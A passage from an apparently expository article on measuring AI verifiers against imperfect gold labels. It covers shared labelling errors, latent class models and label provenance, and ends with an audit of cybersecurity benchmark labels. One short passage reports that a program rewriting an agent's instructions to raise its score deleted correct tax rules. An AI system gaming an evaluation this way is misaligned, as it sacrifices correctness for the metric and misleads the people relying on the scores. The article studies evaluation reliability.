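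Errors that the verifier shares with the human labellers have the opposite effect. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags the same 180 good claims that people labelled as bad, and the 20 bad claims it misses are among the 40 that people labelled as good. Its real error rates are unchanged, but it now flags all 540 claims labelled bad and passes 3,440 of the 3,460 labelled good, so it appears to have 100% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity.

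Foody (2023) simulated both effects for classifiers in general in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. In one simulation, 10% of cases were positive, and the reference labels had 90% sensitivity and specificity. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% appeared to have 50% when its errors were independent of the errors in the labels, and 94% when they coincided. In another simulation, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored up to 0.65 against labels with 30% shared error, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

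Medical researchers encountered the first problem in tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. The established test grows the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and may not grow. A study that uses this test as its reference can therefore mark a newer test wrong for detecting a real infection, as with the COVID-19 scans.

Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model that treats each patient's true infection status as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of results across several tests (*Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*). They applied it to culture and four newer tests on samples from 623 patients, and estimated that culture detected only 82% of infections and that two of the newer tests had both sensitivity and specificity above 97%. All four newer tests had appeared less accurate when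 culture was the reference standard.

A builder could use latent class models to compare several verifiers without gold labels, but only if the models allow for shared errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which ignoring shared errors biased the estimates, as did treating an imperfect reference as perfect. Language models often share errors, so verifiers could agree on a wrong answer and all appear accurate.

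A simpler remedy is to have a person recheck every claim where the verifier and the label disagree. In the independent-error example above, this would correct 209 of the 220 wrong labels. In the shared-error example, it would correct only 20 and leave 200 wrong, because the verifier agrees with those labels. People should therefore also recheck a random sample of the claims where the two agree.

Choi and colleagues point out that if nobody knows how reliable the human labels are, testing a verifier against them measures only its agreement with the annotator. Repeated labelling and expert rulings on disputed cases make the labels more accurate, but they cost more.

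### Recording where a reference came from

A correct human judgement can become a wrong gold label. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a program that converted reviewers' notes on contract clauses into labels. The program labelled a clause compliant if a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even when the reviewer's comment explained why the clause was not compliant.

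One agreement with this kind of label lacked mandatory tax clauses. An agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. Another program, which rewrote the agent's instructions to raise the agent's score, then deleted the correct tax rules from those instructions.

A link from the label to the reviewer's comment would have made this error easier to find. For a register of employers, each entry could contain:

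- the value and what it counts, such as 412 employees excluding agency staff
- the original document, with a link
- the date to which the value applies, and the date on which somebody last confirmed it
- whether a person, an import program or a model produced the entry

The last item matters because labels from different origins can look the same. In another of Wahi's test sets, on code quality, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 folders, and a model adjusted to match their scores labelled the other 39. A test on those 39 measures agreement with that model.

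The register should also state what it leaves out. In the experiment with internet standards, a general warning that the record was incomplete brought back false alarms. A specific note, such as "does not include plants opened since June", might avoid some of these because it gives the verifier no reason to doubt the other entries, but the experiment did not include such a note.

When the generator's source conflicts with the register, the verifier should send both values, with their sources and dates, to a person. Either value may be wrong, or the two may use different dates or definitions. If the register is wrong, the person should correct it and keep the old value in its history. The builder can then rerun earlier checks that relied on the entry, if the verifier recorded which entries it used.

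Letting the verifier correct the register would be faster, but its mistakes would then become part of its own reference, and the next test against the register would count them as correct.

### Using verifiers to audit the reference

A verifier can still help people find errors in a reference. Berriche and colleagues audited 48,662 cybersecurity questions from eight sets. As in the text-to-SQL audits, they started by looking for disagreement. They had ten models answer the questions and flagged 1,140 where at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and that answer differed from the gold label.

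GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged labels, using web search restricted to a ranked list of authoritative sources. Official vulnerability databases and technical standards ranked above software vendors' notices. The verifier returned "uncertain" if the evidence was insufficient or if the ranking could not resolve a conflict between sources.

| Result | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label wrong, models' answer right | 238 | 23.8% |
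| Gold label right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One of the 238 wrong labels was for a question that asked for the total length of an internet data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The gold label was 60 bytes, but the standard defines the total length as the header plus the content, which is 52 bytes.

Disagreement was useful for choosing which labels to check, but it was a poor reason to change them. If the researchers had replaced every checked label with the models' answer, they would have corrected 238 labels and made 653 correct labels wrong.

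Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and upheld 46. Two of the others were wrong, and the cited evidence was not enough to decide the remaining two. GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models whose answers had produced the flags, so it may have been biased toward accepting its own answers.

Some of the 238 are also debatable. The official record for one vulnerability contained two assessments, one from the US National Vulnerability Database and one from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The gold label followed the first, but GPT-5.4 marked the label wrong because the description mentioned only a loss of service, which fits the second. The two authorities disagree, so a person should decide which one the reference follows.

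The 23.8% is the share of wrong labels among the checked flags, not among all 48,662 questions. Like the text-to-SQL audit, the method misses errors that the models share. It also misses a wrong label if no single answer reaches half. To estimate the overall error rate, people would have to check a random sample.

An audit like this mainly saves people time. Someone who trusted the 653 "gold label right" verdicts would have 345 of the 998 labels left to review, although a few of the 653 may also be wrong. Berriche and colleagues recommend repeating such audits periodically in fields where the facts change, and storing every model's original output. A builder who also stores a verifier's verdicts can recalculate its sensitivity and specificity after each label correction without rerunning it.
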